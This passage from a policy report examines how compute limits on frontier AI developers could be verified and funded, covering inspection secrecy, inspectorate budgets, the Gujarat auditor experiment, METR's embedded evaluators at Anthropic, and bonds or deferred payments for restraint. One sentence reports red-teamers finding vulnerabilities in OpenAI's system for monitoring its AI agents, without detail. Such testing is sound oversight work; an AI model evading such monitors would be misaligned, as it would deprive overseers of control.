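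In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support the development of such tools. The think tank IFP has since recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Baker and colleagues list the main needs as research funding, pilot programmes and adversarial testing, and include philanthropists among the possible funders. A consortium could pay for all of these before any company or state accepted a limit. This would be a cheap first task, and contributors could begin it without agreeing on the size of the cap.

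### Assurance and secrecy

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so each side would need to send inspectors to suspicious sites. According to War on the Rocks, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording. They never reached a comprehensive ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that required inspectors.

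Each government based its number on how much doubt it could accept and how much spying it would risk, not on a technical calculation. If instruments had recorded 50 suspicious tremors in a year, three visits would have covered 6% of them and seven would have covered 14%. Inspectors would have chosen the most suspicious sites, which would have improved the odds in both cases, but no seismologist could have said which percentage was enough.

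The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this trade-off helps explain why arms control is so rare. A state will not limit its weapons unless it can see that its rival is doing the same, but the access that would reassure it may also show it how to defeat that rival in a war. An agreement is possible only if one side can tolerate the least access that would satisfy the other. Agreement is hardest to reach when states cannot see enough from outside and inspectors have to enter places where permitted and forbidden work go on side by side.

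Large data centres, like missile silos, are big, fixed and visible from above, but their use is harder to verify. War on the Rocks notes that in biotechnology plants the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or weapons. Similarly, a cluster may serve customers, train a new model and run military programmes in the same week. An inspector who collected enough data to tell these uses apart could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading company trains its models.

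Better analysis does not necessarily help, because software that detects a forbidden run in a stream of data can also extract secrets from harmless reports, including old reports kept until the software improved. Dean and Larsen's two-week disclosures have this problem on a small scale, since rivals could infer from a sudden rise in a company's capabilities share that a new model was on the way. A consortium could keep the breakdown confidential and publish only whether the company had complied. Outsiders would then have to trust the auditor, and the company would no longer be making the detailed public statements for which Dean and Larsen want it to be liable.

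One way to protect sensitive information is to give it to a neutral body. In the War on the Rocks example, a jointly governed secretariat receives narrowly defined records of chip use, compares them with chip inventories, and asks for closer access only if something looks wrong. Neither government sees the other's raw data. A compute consortium would need a similar barrier between its inspectors and its contributors, because some contributors might compete with the company under inspection. But secrecy would still depend on the inspectors' own security and loyalty, and an office that held such records for several frontier developers would be an attractive target for spies.

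The other reply is to let even the inspectors learn very little. The developer puts its records into a sealed computing system that both sides have examined. The system runs the agreed tests and releases only the result. A pass or fail is one bit, while a model with 100 billion weights stored at 16 bits each contains 1.6 trillion bits, so nobody could steal the model through the test results. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* outlines such a design, in which the two sides don't have to trust any digital component in common. The design relies on repeated computation, cross-checks and physical monitoring of the equipment.

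A War on the Rocks article would require that the inspected party be able to verify what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The article says it is conjecture that monitoring of frontier compute could meet this standard against a hostile state. It also points out that a country expecting a lasting lead from AI has little reason to accept any monitoring, however private.

The stakes are lower among companies in one country. Their main fear is the loss of trade secrets, and courts can punish an auditor who leaks them. Companies already show confidential accounts to financial auditors who also work for their competitors. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with domestic rules and extending them abroad later. That order therefore makes sense for verification too, although a consortium that followed it would learn little about how well its methods work against a state.

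## Who pays the inspectors

Checking a compute limit would cost far less than paying anyone to accept it. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, the cost of the 184 staff the institute had earlier recommended. One per cent of what Anthropic raised in its stock market debut would cover that budget for more than nine years, so compensation large enough to influence such a company would far exceed the cost of inspecting it.

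A consortium should keep its inspection and compensation budgets in separate accounts, so that a compensation shortfall cannot stop the inspections, just as KEDO's oil debts did not stop IAEA inspections. Separate accounts would also let contributors start paying for inspections while they are still arguing about compensation.

### Four sources of money

States fund the best-known inspectorates through assessed contributions, which they owe under a fixed formula. The IAEA spends more than €160 million a year from its regular budget on safeguards, the inspections that check whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a total budget of a little over €80 million. Extra inspections can cost far less. When Iran accepted much closer monitoring in 2015, the IAEA put the added cost at €9.2 million a year.

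States that are required to pay may still pay late. The United States must contribute about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget and usually pays near the end of the year, because its financial year starts in October. The OPCW cut back its inspections in 2001 when members fell behind on their payments. Part of the shortfall came from states with chemical weapons, which had to reimburse the OPCW for inspecting their stockpiles and were slow to do so. Members of both organisations lose their vote if they fall two years behind, but a large contributor can cause a cash crisis long before that.

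Budget freezes do their damage more slowly. From the mid-1980s until 2003, the IAEA's members kept its budget almost flat after inflation, although its inspectors had more nuclear material to check every year. The IAEA came to rely on voluntary contributions, above all from the United States, for equipment and expert staff. These contributions kept the inspections going but made a supposedly neutral inspectorate more dependent on one government. A freeze would harm a compute inspectorate sooner, since the number of chips grows much faster than the stock of nuclear material.

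A compulsory fee on industry can fund inspectors without a yearly vote in a legislature. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Congress created it in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Most of its money comes from a fee that listed companies pay in proportion to their market value. Those companies still choose and pay their own auditors, and the fee funds a second layer of inspectors to check those auditors' work.

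The fee has not protected the PCAOB from political pressure. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has to approve the board's budget, and cut it from about $400 million for 2025 to about $362 million for 2026. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a provision to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC. The board survived because the Senate's rules did not allow that provision in the bill. An AI fee would also depend on far fewer payers. Thousands of companies pay the PCAOB, while a fee on frontier developers might have six payers, any of which could leave a large gap in the budget by refusing to pay or going to court.

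Philanthropy is faster to arrange and requires no law. The closest existing example is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In 2024 TED's Audacious Project committed about $17 million to it. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no compensation for its work with AI companies, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free tokens for using them. But donors can lose interest, and some may own shares in the companies being inspected. A consortium that took donations would have to check its donors' investments as well as its inspectors'.

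The remaining option is for the inspected company to pay directly. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies, can let a foreign investment go ahead on conditions that protect national security. Those conditions often require the companies to hire an outside monitor at their own expense. The agencies approve the choice, and the monitor reports to them. The monitors have no common budget because each company pays its own.

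The government's power over both sides makes this tolerable. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former CFIUS official explains that the law requires CFIUS agreements to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The official contrasts them with September's White House accord, in which the companies merely "believe" that each of them "should" adopt controls and audits. A government lawyer would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement, because nobody could show that a company had broken an agreement that used them.

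### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when companies pay their own inspectors comes from polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year project with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors were chosen and paid.

Gujarat had required yearly audits of its more polluting plants since 1996. An auditor visited each plant three times a year, measured its pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (some $480 at the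 time), while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. For what they were paid, many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
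- A central pool paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and a small profit. The researchers had raised this money themselves, so the plants did not pay into the pool.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning. They tested for the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings had matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

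Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise measurements at plants under the old rules to find out how honest ordinary audits were. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, and that 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Auditors seem to have written down numbers that would satisfy the regulator without looking too good.

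Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. The new rules reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules in the same year (nine firms in the first year and 15 in the second), and the result holds when Duflo and colleagues compare each auditor only with itself. The improvement therefore came from the same firms reporting more honestly at plants where the rules rewarded honesty, not from better auditors joining the scheme.

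Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average pollution had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest change compared with the usual spread between readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for large violations. In the year before the experiment, about a tenth of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once.

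The experiment tested the four changes together, so it does not isolate the effect of each. Duflo and colleagues have separate, non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. Higher pay alone probably would not have been enough. They estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor 26,000 rupees more than the usual practice, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. Without checks, an auditor would still have made more money by taking the higher fee and skipping the measurements.

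The reforms did nothing about plants that avoided the audit altogether. In each of the two years, about 30% of the plants under the new rules submitted no report, much the same as before. Some had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them, and others risked a penalty.

### From 473 plants to a handful of developers

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. The conflict of interest seems likely to exist in AI too, since a developer that hires its own auditor can replace one who is too strict. It is less certain that the remedy would work there.

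A regulator can't easily disqualify auditors when there are few of them. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, so the regulator could disqualify a bad one and still have enough left. If only three organisations could audit a frontier developer, disqualifying one would leave a third of the work undone, and the auditors would know that this made the threat weaker. Random assignment would also spread secrets, which is a much smaller concern for textile plants than for AI developers, because an auditor who moved between developers would learn how each of them trains its models.

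The repeat checks would need a different design too. With six developers, a 20% sample would cover about one company a year, which is too few to compare auditors. But the audited reports that Dean and Larsen propose cover many workloads, and a second team could recheck a fifth of those at every company. If an auditor had wrongly cleared ten workloads, the chance that the second team would pick at least one of them is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. This would work only if the company kept its logs and could not alter them afterwards.

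A second team can recount chips or recalculate chip-hours, just as it can repeat a pollution measurement with the same instrument. But deciding whether a project is capabilities research takes judgement, and two honest experts may disagree. If auditors earned a bonus for matching the second team's classification, some would try to guess it. A consortium should probably link pay to accuracy only for chip and chip-hour counts, and have the second team publish its reasons when it disagrees about a classification.

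Auditors of AI developers also face larger temptations than the auditors in Gujarat, for whom a false report was worth a few hundred dollars. Even if auditors receive flat pay from a pool, a developer can offer their staff well-paid jobs, and possibly shares, after the audit, without any explicit bribe.

Finally, the plants responded to honest audits because the regulator could penalize them. If a consortium could only publish its findings, better auditors might produce more accurate reports without changing what developers do.

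### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started work inside the company. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because METR's staff may also work with other companies and it fears leaks. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the six are doing.

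METR may publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories that the two agreed on beforehand. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. This is a sensible safeguard because it exposes a company that overuses redactions to public criticism.

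Other evaluators have weaker terms. Anthropic has set up three tiers of access, with METR alone in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Earlier the same week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

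According to Clubic, Anthropic's criteria for such evaluators include owning no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR also has a policy of refusing compensation, so its donors probably pay the six salaries while Anthropic provides the desks and computers. METR has no fee to lose if it criticises Anthropic, but it could lose its access, since Anthropic chose METR and entered the arrangement voluntarily. Experts who spoke to Reuters raised this worry about both Anthropic and OpenAI.

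There is some evidence that unpaid evaluators will publish unwelcome findings. METR's *Updates* lists a project in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, and METR published an account on 22 October. METR has also published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report since the embedding began. These are risk reviews, though, and nobody has yet tested whether METR would declare a company in breach of a limit that cost the company billions of dollars.

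Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. It concedes that the parallel is imperfect, and funding is one of the differences. The US agency that supervises national banks pays its examiners from compulsory fees on those banks, and a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says that large banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff, and that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. Krell works for a security vendor and has no inside knowledge of the arrangement, but six does seem too few for a company of Anthropic's size.

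A compute auditor would also need a guarantee that it can publish its finding on compliance, which these terms do not clearly provide. Infobae reports that Anthropic treats information about its compute and training as commercially sensitive. If the agreed redactions covered compute figures, an evaluator might know that the company had exceeded a limit but be unable to publish by how much. A consortium's contract should state that nobody may redact the finding on compliance.

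### Rules for choosing and paying evaluators

In June, four months before METR moved in, Anthropic (2026) proposed a US law that would address some of these problems. It would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Each would have to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the company's risk report.

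Under Anthropic's wording, the evaluator could not have a "financial interest" in the developer. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes this as a ban on financial ties, which is stricter. An auditor paid by a company has a financial tie to it, but not necessarily a financial interest in the sense of owning part of it. Anthropic suggests that governments could pay evaluators or arrange pooled funding, possibly through a common industry fund, to build up the profession. It does not forbid a developer from paying its evaluator directly.

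Anthropic also worries about "evaluator shopping", in which a company looks for the least demanding evaluator. As possible remedies, it says government agencies could rate evaluators and could assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. It also suggests that evaluators disclose their funding and shareholdings, and wait for a period before taking a job with a developer.

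With all its options in force, Anthropic's proposal would look a lot like the Gujarat scheme, with random assignment and a central pool, but without the repeat checks. Anthropic's example of a rating criterion is the rigour of an evaluator's public reasoning, but an evaluator can reason rigorously from false numbers. The auditors in Gujarat filed tidy reports for years, and the regulator could not measure how many were false until someone repeated the measurements. For a compute limit, repeat checks would probably be the most valuable addition to the proposal.

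Anthropic would eventually like a government agency to be able to do the evaluators' work, and perhaps replace them. Developers would then no longer choose their evaluators, but the inspectors' funding would depend on the kind of budget votes that have caused problems for the IAEA.

States have acted faster than Congress. Anthropic supported Illinois's audit law, SB 315, and the transparency laws in California and New York. Requiring audits creates work for auditors, but it won't make them independent if the developer still chooses and pays them. Gujarat's plants had already been legally required to undergo audits for 13 years when the experiment began.

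### Money for verification research

Inspectors will also need better tools, and few people are paid to build them. IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, and calls that count optimistic. Its proposed budget for CAISI works out to about $460,000 per employee, including overheads. At that rate, employing the entire field would cost about $23 million a year.

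IFP's main proposal for enlarging the field is an AI Verification Consortium, or AIVEC, which CAISI would lead jointly with industry. Companies, donors and government would pool their money in it, so it resembles the kind of consortium a compute limit would need. But AIVEC would only develop the tools, and would not hold anyone to a limit or pay for restraint. IFP thinks philanthropists could start it without the government, but expects it would then struggle to get the leading AI companies to work together, or to know which agreements governments might want to verify.

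Much of the money would go to hardware. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes tens of millions. IFP hopes that AI and cloud companies will donate equipment, but the companies under inspection would then be supplying the machines on which researchers develop the inspections. Accepting chips from several rival companies would be safer than accepting them from one.

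For well-defined problems, IFP recommends prizes that donors would pay only if somebody succeeded. One prize could be for software that uses power readings and similar data to identify what kind of work a data centre is doing. A larger contest would give each team a small cluster and have the teams make mock agreements about how to use the clusters. Teams could then win money by breaking an agreement without getting caught, or by proving that another team had broken one. This contest seems an especially good use of a small budget, because it pays people to look for weaknesses before a real developer has a reason to exploit them.

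IFP also wants research programmes at DARPA, the US military's research agency, and at the National Science Foundation. IFP cites the precedent of Project Vela, which developed ways to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 test ban. Private companies are unlikely to pay for comparable work on AI, since most of the technology is far from having a market.

Some of IFP's ideas for CAISI would mix roles that a consortium ought to separate. CAISI would place staff inside AI companies and also contract with those companies to support safety work, for example by subsidising compute for their alignment teams. An agency that does both might hesitate to report violations by a company it subsidises.

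### A rough annual budget

The budget below is this report's own calculation, based on guessed staff numbers and the figure of $460,000 per employee from IFP's plan for CAISI. It assumes the limit applies to six developers with 40 large data centres between them.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors inside companies | 12 at each developer, twice METR's team at Anthropic (72 staff) | $33 million |
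| Site inspectors | Two people visit each site monthly; each visit takes each of them five working days, out of 200 a year (24 staff) | $11 million |
| Repeat checks | One person for every five auditors and inspectors (19 staff) | $9 million |
| Chip register and search for undeclared sites | 30 staff | $14 million |
| Management, legal work and security | 35 staff | $16 million |
| Travel | 960 trips at $5,000 | $5 million |
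| Monitoring equipment | $500,000 per site | $20 million |
| Trusted computers for rerunning declared work | 1,000 H100s at about $31,000 each, replaced every four years, plus power and hosting | $10 million |
| Verification research | 50 researchers | $23 million |
| Reserve | 20% of the items above | $28 million |
| **Total** | | **$169 million** |

The total is about the same as the IAEA's safeguards budget and less than half of the PCAOB's budget. It excludes compensation, national intelligence work, and developers' record-keeping costs. The reserve would take five years to reach one year's running costs, so a founding grant should probably fill it at the start, when a late payment would do the most damage.

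The estimated cost depends more on the number of visits than on most of the other guesses. Monthly visits are enough only if inspectors can trust the records kept between visits. If they can't, and have to visit every six days on average to catch a two-week training run, the consortium would need 96 more inspectors, 19 more people for repeat checks and five times as much travel, raising the total to about $255 million.

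For a limit within one country, a compulsory fee paid into a pool seems the best long-term source of this money, with the consortium choosing the auditors. Donors could pay for the research and the first year or two, before any law requires the fee. If the six developers split the $169 million equally, each would owe about $28 million a year, or 0.03% of what Anthropic raised in November. They could easily afford this, but if one stopped paying, the inspectorate would lose a sixth of its income, so a government or another contributor would have to guarantee the missing share.

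## Deferred and conditional payments for restraint

Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for paying AI developers to hold back. Paying even one developer to do so would cost billions, while inspecting six might cost $169 million a year. Proposals for international AI agreements instead offer states a share of the technology's benefits if they join. People in informal online discussions have suggested paying AI researchers to stop work, and one guess put the price at $1 trillion, but nobody has turned this into a scheme. Anyone designing such payments therefore has to borrow from economics and other fields.

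### Who holds the money

A consortium could use six instruments. They differ mainly in who has the money while everyone waits to see whether the restrained party complies.

| Instrument | Who holds the money at first | What releases it |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone grant | The consortium | The restrained party completes a stated step |
| Escrow | A neutral party, such as a bank, with the contributors' money | A clean inspection report sends it to the restrained party; a breach sends it back |
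| Performance bond | A neutral party, with the restrained party's own money | A clean report returns it; a breach forfeits it |
| Deferred repayment | The restrained party, as a loan | Each clean year postpones or cancels part of the debt; a breach makes all of it due |
| Purchase of idle compute | The consortium | Inspectors confirm that the chips stayed off or did only permitted work |
| Payment in kind | Whoever supplies the chips, model access or other benefits | The supply continues as long as the restrained party complies |

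Milestone grants suit one-time jobs, such as fitting network taps to a developer's data centres. They are poor at keeping a cap in force for years, because a developer that has collected the last grant loses nothing by breaking the cap.

Escrow protects the restrained party if contributors change their minds, and protects contributors if the restrained party takes the money and exceeds the limit. The contract has to specify what happens if nobody can certify compliance, the problem that stopped Norway's payments to Brazil in 2019. A sensible default would refund the contributors if the restrained party had shut the inspectors out, and pay the restrained party if the contributors had stopped funding the inspectors.

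Deferred repayment resembles KEDO's plan to supply North Korea's reactors on interest-free terms. If money earns 5% a year, an interest-free loan of $10 billion due in ten years includes a gift worth about $3.9 billion today. The threat to call in the loan works only if the borrower still has the money. A consortium that has lent a developer billions would also have a financial interest in the developer's success, which conflicts with its role as a body that may have to rule against the developer.

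### How much has to be at stake

Suppose a restrained party would gain *G* by breaking the limit during some period. Inspectors would catch the breach with probability *p* and wrongly accuse a compliant party with probability *f*. Any party they accuse loses a sum *B*, which could be a forfeited bond or a withheld payment.

A party that breaches expects to gain *G* − *pB*. A party that complies expects to lose *fB*, because inspectors sometimes make mistakes. Complying is at least as attractive when −*fB* ≥ *G* − *pB*, which rearranges to:

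*B* ≥ *G* ÷ (*p* − *f*)

If a breach is worth $5 billion, and inspectors catch half of all breaches but wrongly accuse 5% of compliant parties, the stake must be at least $11.1 billion to deter it. If inspectors catch only a tenth of breaches, the minimum rises to $100 billion. If they accuse compliant and non-compliant parties equally often, no stake is large enough.

False accusations raise the required stake most when detection is weak. If inspectors catch half of breaches, cutting the false accusation rate from 5% to 1% lowers the stake from $11.1 billion to $10.2 billion. If they catch a tenth, the same cut lowers it from $100 billion to about $56 billion.

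The $5 billion figure is illustrative, but one company's spending suggests that it is a reasonable order of magnitude. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates from the company's prospectus that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. That is about $1 billion a month, and the company presumably expects to gain at least as much from it, so $5 billion would correspond to about five months of forbidden research. The spending was about five times that of a year earlier, so a suitable figure for 2027 could be much higher.

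### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats *G* as a sum of money that a larger sum can outweigh. A developer or state that expects a breach to give it a decisive lead may not be deterred by any forfeit, because it could hope to ignore the consortium afterwards. A party also cannot stake more than it owns. An op-ed in Common Dreams cites a valuation for Anthropic of nearly $2 trillion before its flotation. Even if the company could stake all of that, and inspectors caught half of breaches, the stake would deter only gains of up to about $900 billion. A more realistic ceiling is its cash, which thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts at about $131 billion before the flotation. Staking that would deter gains of up to $59 billion with the better inspectors and $6.6 billion with the worse ones.

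Payments can discourage breaches that offer ordinary commercial gains. If a breach might decide the whole competition, a consortium would need inspectors who detect it early enough for someone to stop it.

The required stake can also rise during an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a scenario in which the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Both countries keep adding compute during the pause, so a secret project needs less and less time to reach the frontier. According to the paper, that time shrinks faster when the two countries are more alike.

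Suppose a secret project would take 16 months at the start of a pause, and inspectors have a 50% chance of finding it in that time. If its compute doubles every year and the monthly chance of discovery stays the same, the figures change as follows. The stake is based on a prize of $5 billion and a 5% rate of false accusations over 16 months, with a proportionately lower rate over shorter periods.

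| Years into the pause | Length of the secret project | Chance of discovery | Stake required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 months | 50% | $11 billion |
| 1 | 8 months | 29% | $19 billion |
| 2 | 4 months | 16% | $34 billion |
| 3 | 2 months | 8% | $65 billion |
| 4 | 1 month | 4% | $127 billion |

If a consortium fixed the stake on the first day, it would be far too small by the third year, even if the inspectors remained just as good. The consortium would have to raise the stake every year, inspect more often, or limit the growth of compute as well as its use.

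A company caught cheating could lose customers, government contracts and its supply of chips as well as its bond, and its executives could face prosecution. These risks help deter cheating without tying up money, so a consortium backed by a government could require a smaller bond.

### The sums against a developer's accounts

KEDO spent between $2 billion and $2.5 billion in total on the reactors, the oil and its own running costs. The $11 billion stake, which the formula gives for a single developer, is four or five times as much. The $100 billion stake would be 19 times the total that richer countries have agreed to give the Multilateral Fund since 1991.

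A frontier developer could probably afford an $11 billion bond. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. A bond of that size would take up about 8% of the cash Anthropic held before its IPO, while a $100 billion bond would take up three-quarters.

However, Anthropic has promised much of its future income to its suppliers. Published estimates of the total differ because they come from different documents. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that the overall figure was redacted in the prospectus of 26 October. Reuters had found at least $518 billion in an earlier confidential version, about 80% of it payable whether or not Anthropic uses the compute. MarketWatch counted up to $807 billion, including some spending that may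 not happen. Mint later reported $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, about half of it due by the end of 2030.

Paying a developer to leave contracted compute idle would be very expensive. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals alone will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. In Dean and Larsen's example, a restricted company cuts capabilities work from 66% of its compute to 20%. A consortium that paid Anthropic to leave the difference unused would have to cover 46% of that bill, or about $47 billion a year, for one developer.

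Restraint costs a developer much less if it may sell the compute it no longer uses for research. Under the simplest of the AI Futures Project's proposals, a temporary pause, companies would use all their compute to serve outside customers and switch off only what they could not sell. Anthropic says customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. In the first half of 2026, it took in $6.80 for every dollar it spent on serving customers. Each additional dollar spent would bring in less, because a large increase in supply would push prices down, but a developer under a research cap might well earn more at first.

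Whether a restricted developer would keep earning more depends on its rivals. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while its compute bills are fixed. If an unrestrained competitor released a much better model, the restricted company could be left with more serving capacity than its remaining customers need. So the compensation a developer needs depends heavily on how many of its competitors accept the same limit.

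A consortium could also buy some of the freed compute and give it to safety researchers outside the company. The AI Futures Project proposes letting developers meet part of their safety quota by donating compute to nonprofits. If the consortium paid for such donations, its money would fund research as well as restraint.

### Why a bond is cheaper than a subsidy

With a subsidy, contributors pay the full stake to every party that complies. In the $11.1 billion example, a compliant developer would collect its payment 95% of the time, so contributors would pay about $10.6 billion per period on average. With a bond, the developer supplies the $11.1 billion and gets it back.

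The bond still costs the developer money. If the deposit earns 4% a year in government debt and the developer could have earned 10% by investing in its own business, it loses 6% of $11.1 billion over a year, or about $670 million. It also faces a 5% chance of losing the bond by mistake, an expected loss of about $560 million. Contributors could reimburse both for only about $1.2 billion.

That saving assumes the developer has already agreed to the limit, because the bond gives it a reason to comply but no reason to agree in the first place. If contributors also have to replace the $5 billion the developer gives up by complying, the total rises to $6.2 billion, still about 40% less than the subsidy. They could avoid that extra $5 billion if a law imposed the limit, or if the developer wanted its rivals restrained badly enough to accept the same limit.

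A bond becomes much less attractive when inspections are unreliable. With a $100 billion stake, the developer would lose $6 billion a year in returns and an average of another $5 billion a year in wrongful forfeits. The bond would therefore cost the developer $11 billion a year to guard against a breach worth $5 billion.

Developers might refuse even the smaller bond. The deposit would tie up cash they may need for their fixed compute bills, and lenders might ask for better terms. Developers would also have to trust the inspectors with $11 billion. Some of the contributors could be their competitors, so the forfeited money should not go to the contributors, who would then profit from a finding of breach. The contract could send it to verification research, for example.

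Anthropic's prospectus suggests a more basic reason to refuse such a bond. In thezvi's reading, the company's central business plan is recursive self-improvement, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A bond against that activity would be hard to explain to shareholders. The Common Dreams op-ed argues that the non-cancellable contracts already strongly discourage any pause. It calls for the Securities and Exchange Commission to make Anthropic disclose whether it could pause for safety without a penalty under those contracts.

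The op-ed also objects that bonds, insurance and compensation funds assume money can make up for harm, which it can't do after a catastrophe. This is right about bonds meant to compensate victims, but a bond for a compute limit is meant to deter a breach by making it unprofitable, before any harm occurs. If it fails to deter the breach, the forfeited money will be of little use.

### Contributors who put off paying

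Paying for restraint only after it has happened protects contributors, but the restrained party bears the loss if the contributors don't pay. Villagers in the Solomon Islands agreed with an American conservation group, the Earth Island Institute, to protect bottlenose dolphins in exchange for 2.4 million Solomon Islands dollars. After receiving little of the money, the villagers killed as many as 900 dolphins. Harstad (2013) uses the case in *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages* to introduce a general problem with buying restraint.

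His model has an owner who can cut down a forest and a buyer who wants it left standing. Unlike a car buyer, he already has what he wants, so he would rather pay later, as long as the owner doesn't cut in the meantime. If the owner expected him to buy soon, she would wait for the money, and he would have no reason to hurry. If she were certain to cut at once, he would buy at once, and she would again prefer to wait. Neither expectation is stable, so in each period the owner cuts with some probability and the buyer buys with some probability.

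Let *C* be what the owner earns by cutting, *E* the buyer's loss if she cuts, *P* the price, and *δ* the value today of one dollar next period. If the buyer gains nothing from owning the forest himself, the probabilities when *P* is above *C*/*δ* and below *E* are:

- chance that the buyer buys = *C*/(*P* − *C*) × (1 − *δ*)/*δ*
- chance that the owner cuts, if he hasn't bought = (1 − *δ*)*P*/(*E* − *δP*)

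Suppose cutting the forest is worth 5 to the owner, the buyer would lose 20 if it were cut, the price is 10 and *δ* is 0.9. In each period the buyer buys with probability 11%, and if the buyer doesn't, the owner cuts with probability 9%. The buyer ends up with the forest 58% of the time and the owner cuts it 42% of the time, although the buyer's loss from cutting is four times the owner's gain.

Contributors to a compute limit would also be tempted to withhold payment. If a developer postpones a training run on its own initiative, as Anthropic did in November, governments and donors get the delay without paying and can wait to see whether it lasts.

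Harstad's result depends on the buyer being free not to negotiate. He notes that if the buyer could not avoid negotiating, the two sides would agree immediately. Requiring members to pay contributions set by a formula into escrow before the limit takes effect would remove much of that freedom. A single fund may also help. An early version of Harstad's paper found that owners cut more when several buyers are interested, presumably because each buyer leaves the purchase to the others, but his 2013 version finds that the stable outcomes are the same as with one buyer.

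Harstad also compares buying a forest with renting its conservation period by period. A consortium could only rent restraint, since a developer keeps its staff and knowledge and can start again whenever the payments stop. Renting has the same flaw as buying, because a renter can also put off paying. Harstad (2016), the published version, finds renting better only if logging is very profitable and a purchased forest would be expensive to protect. Both conditions probably hold for frontier AI.

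### Expanding in order to be paid to stop

The owner in Harstad's model gains nothing by making the forest more valuable to the buyer, but has a strong incentive to raise the profit from cutting, for example by building logging roads. The buyer must then be more likely to buy in order to keep her from cutting. In the example above, raising the profit from 5 to 6 at the same price increases the buyer's chance of buying in each period from 11% to 17%. A developer that expected a consortium to buy restraint would have a similar reason to build another data centre first.

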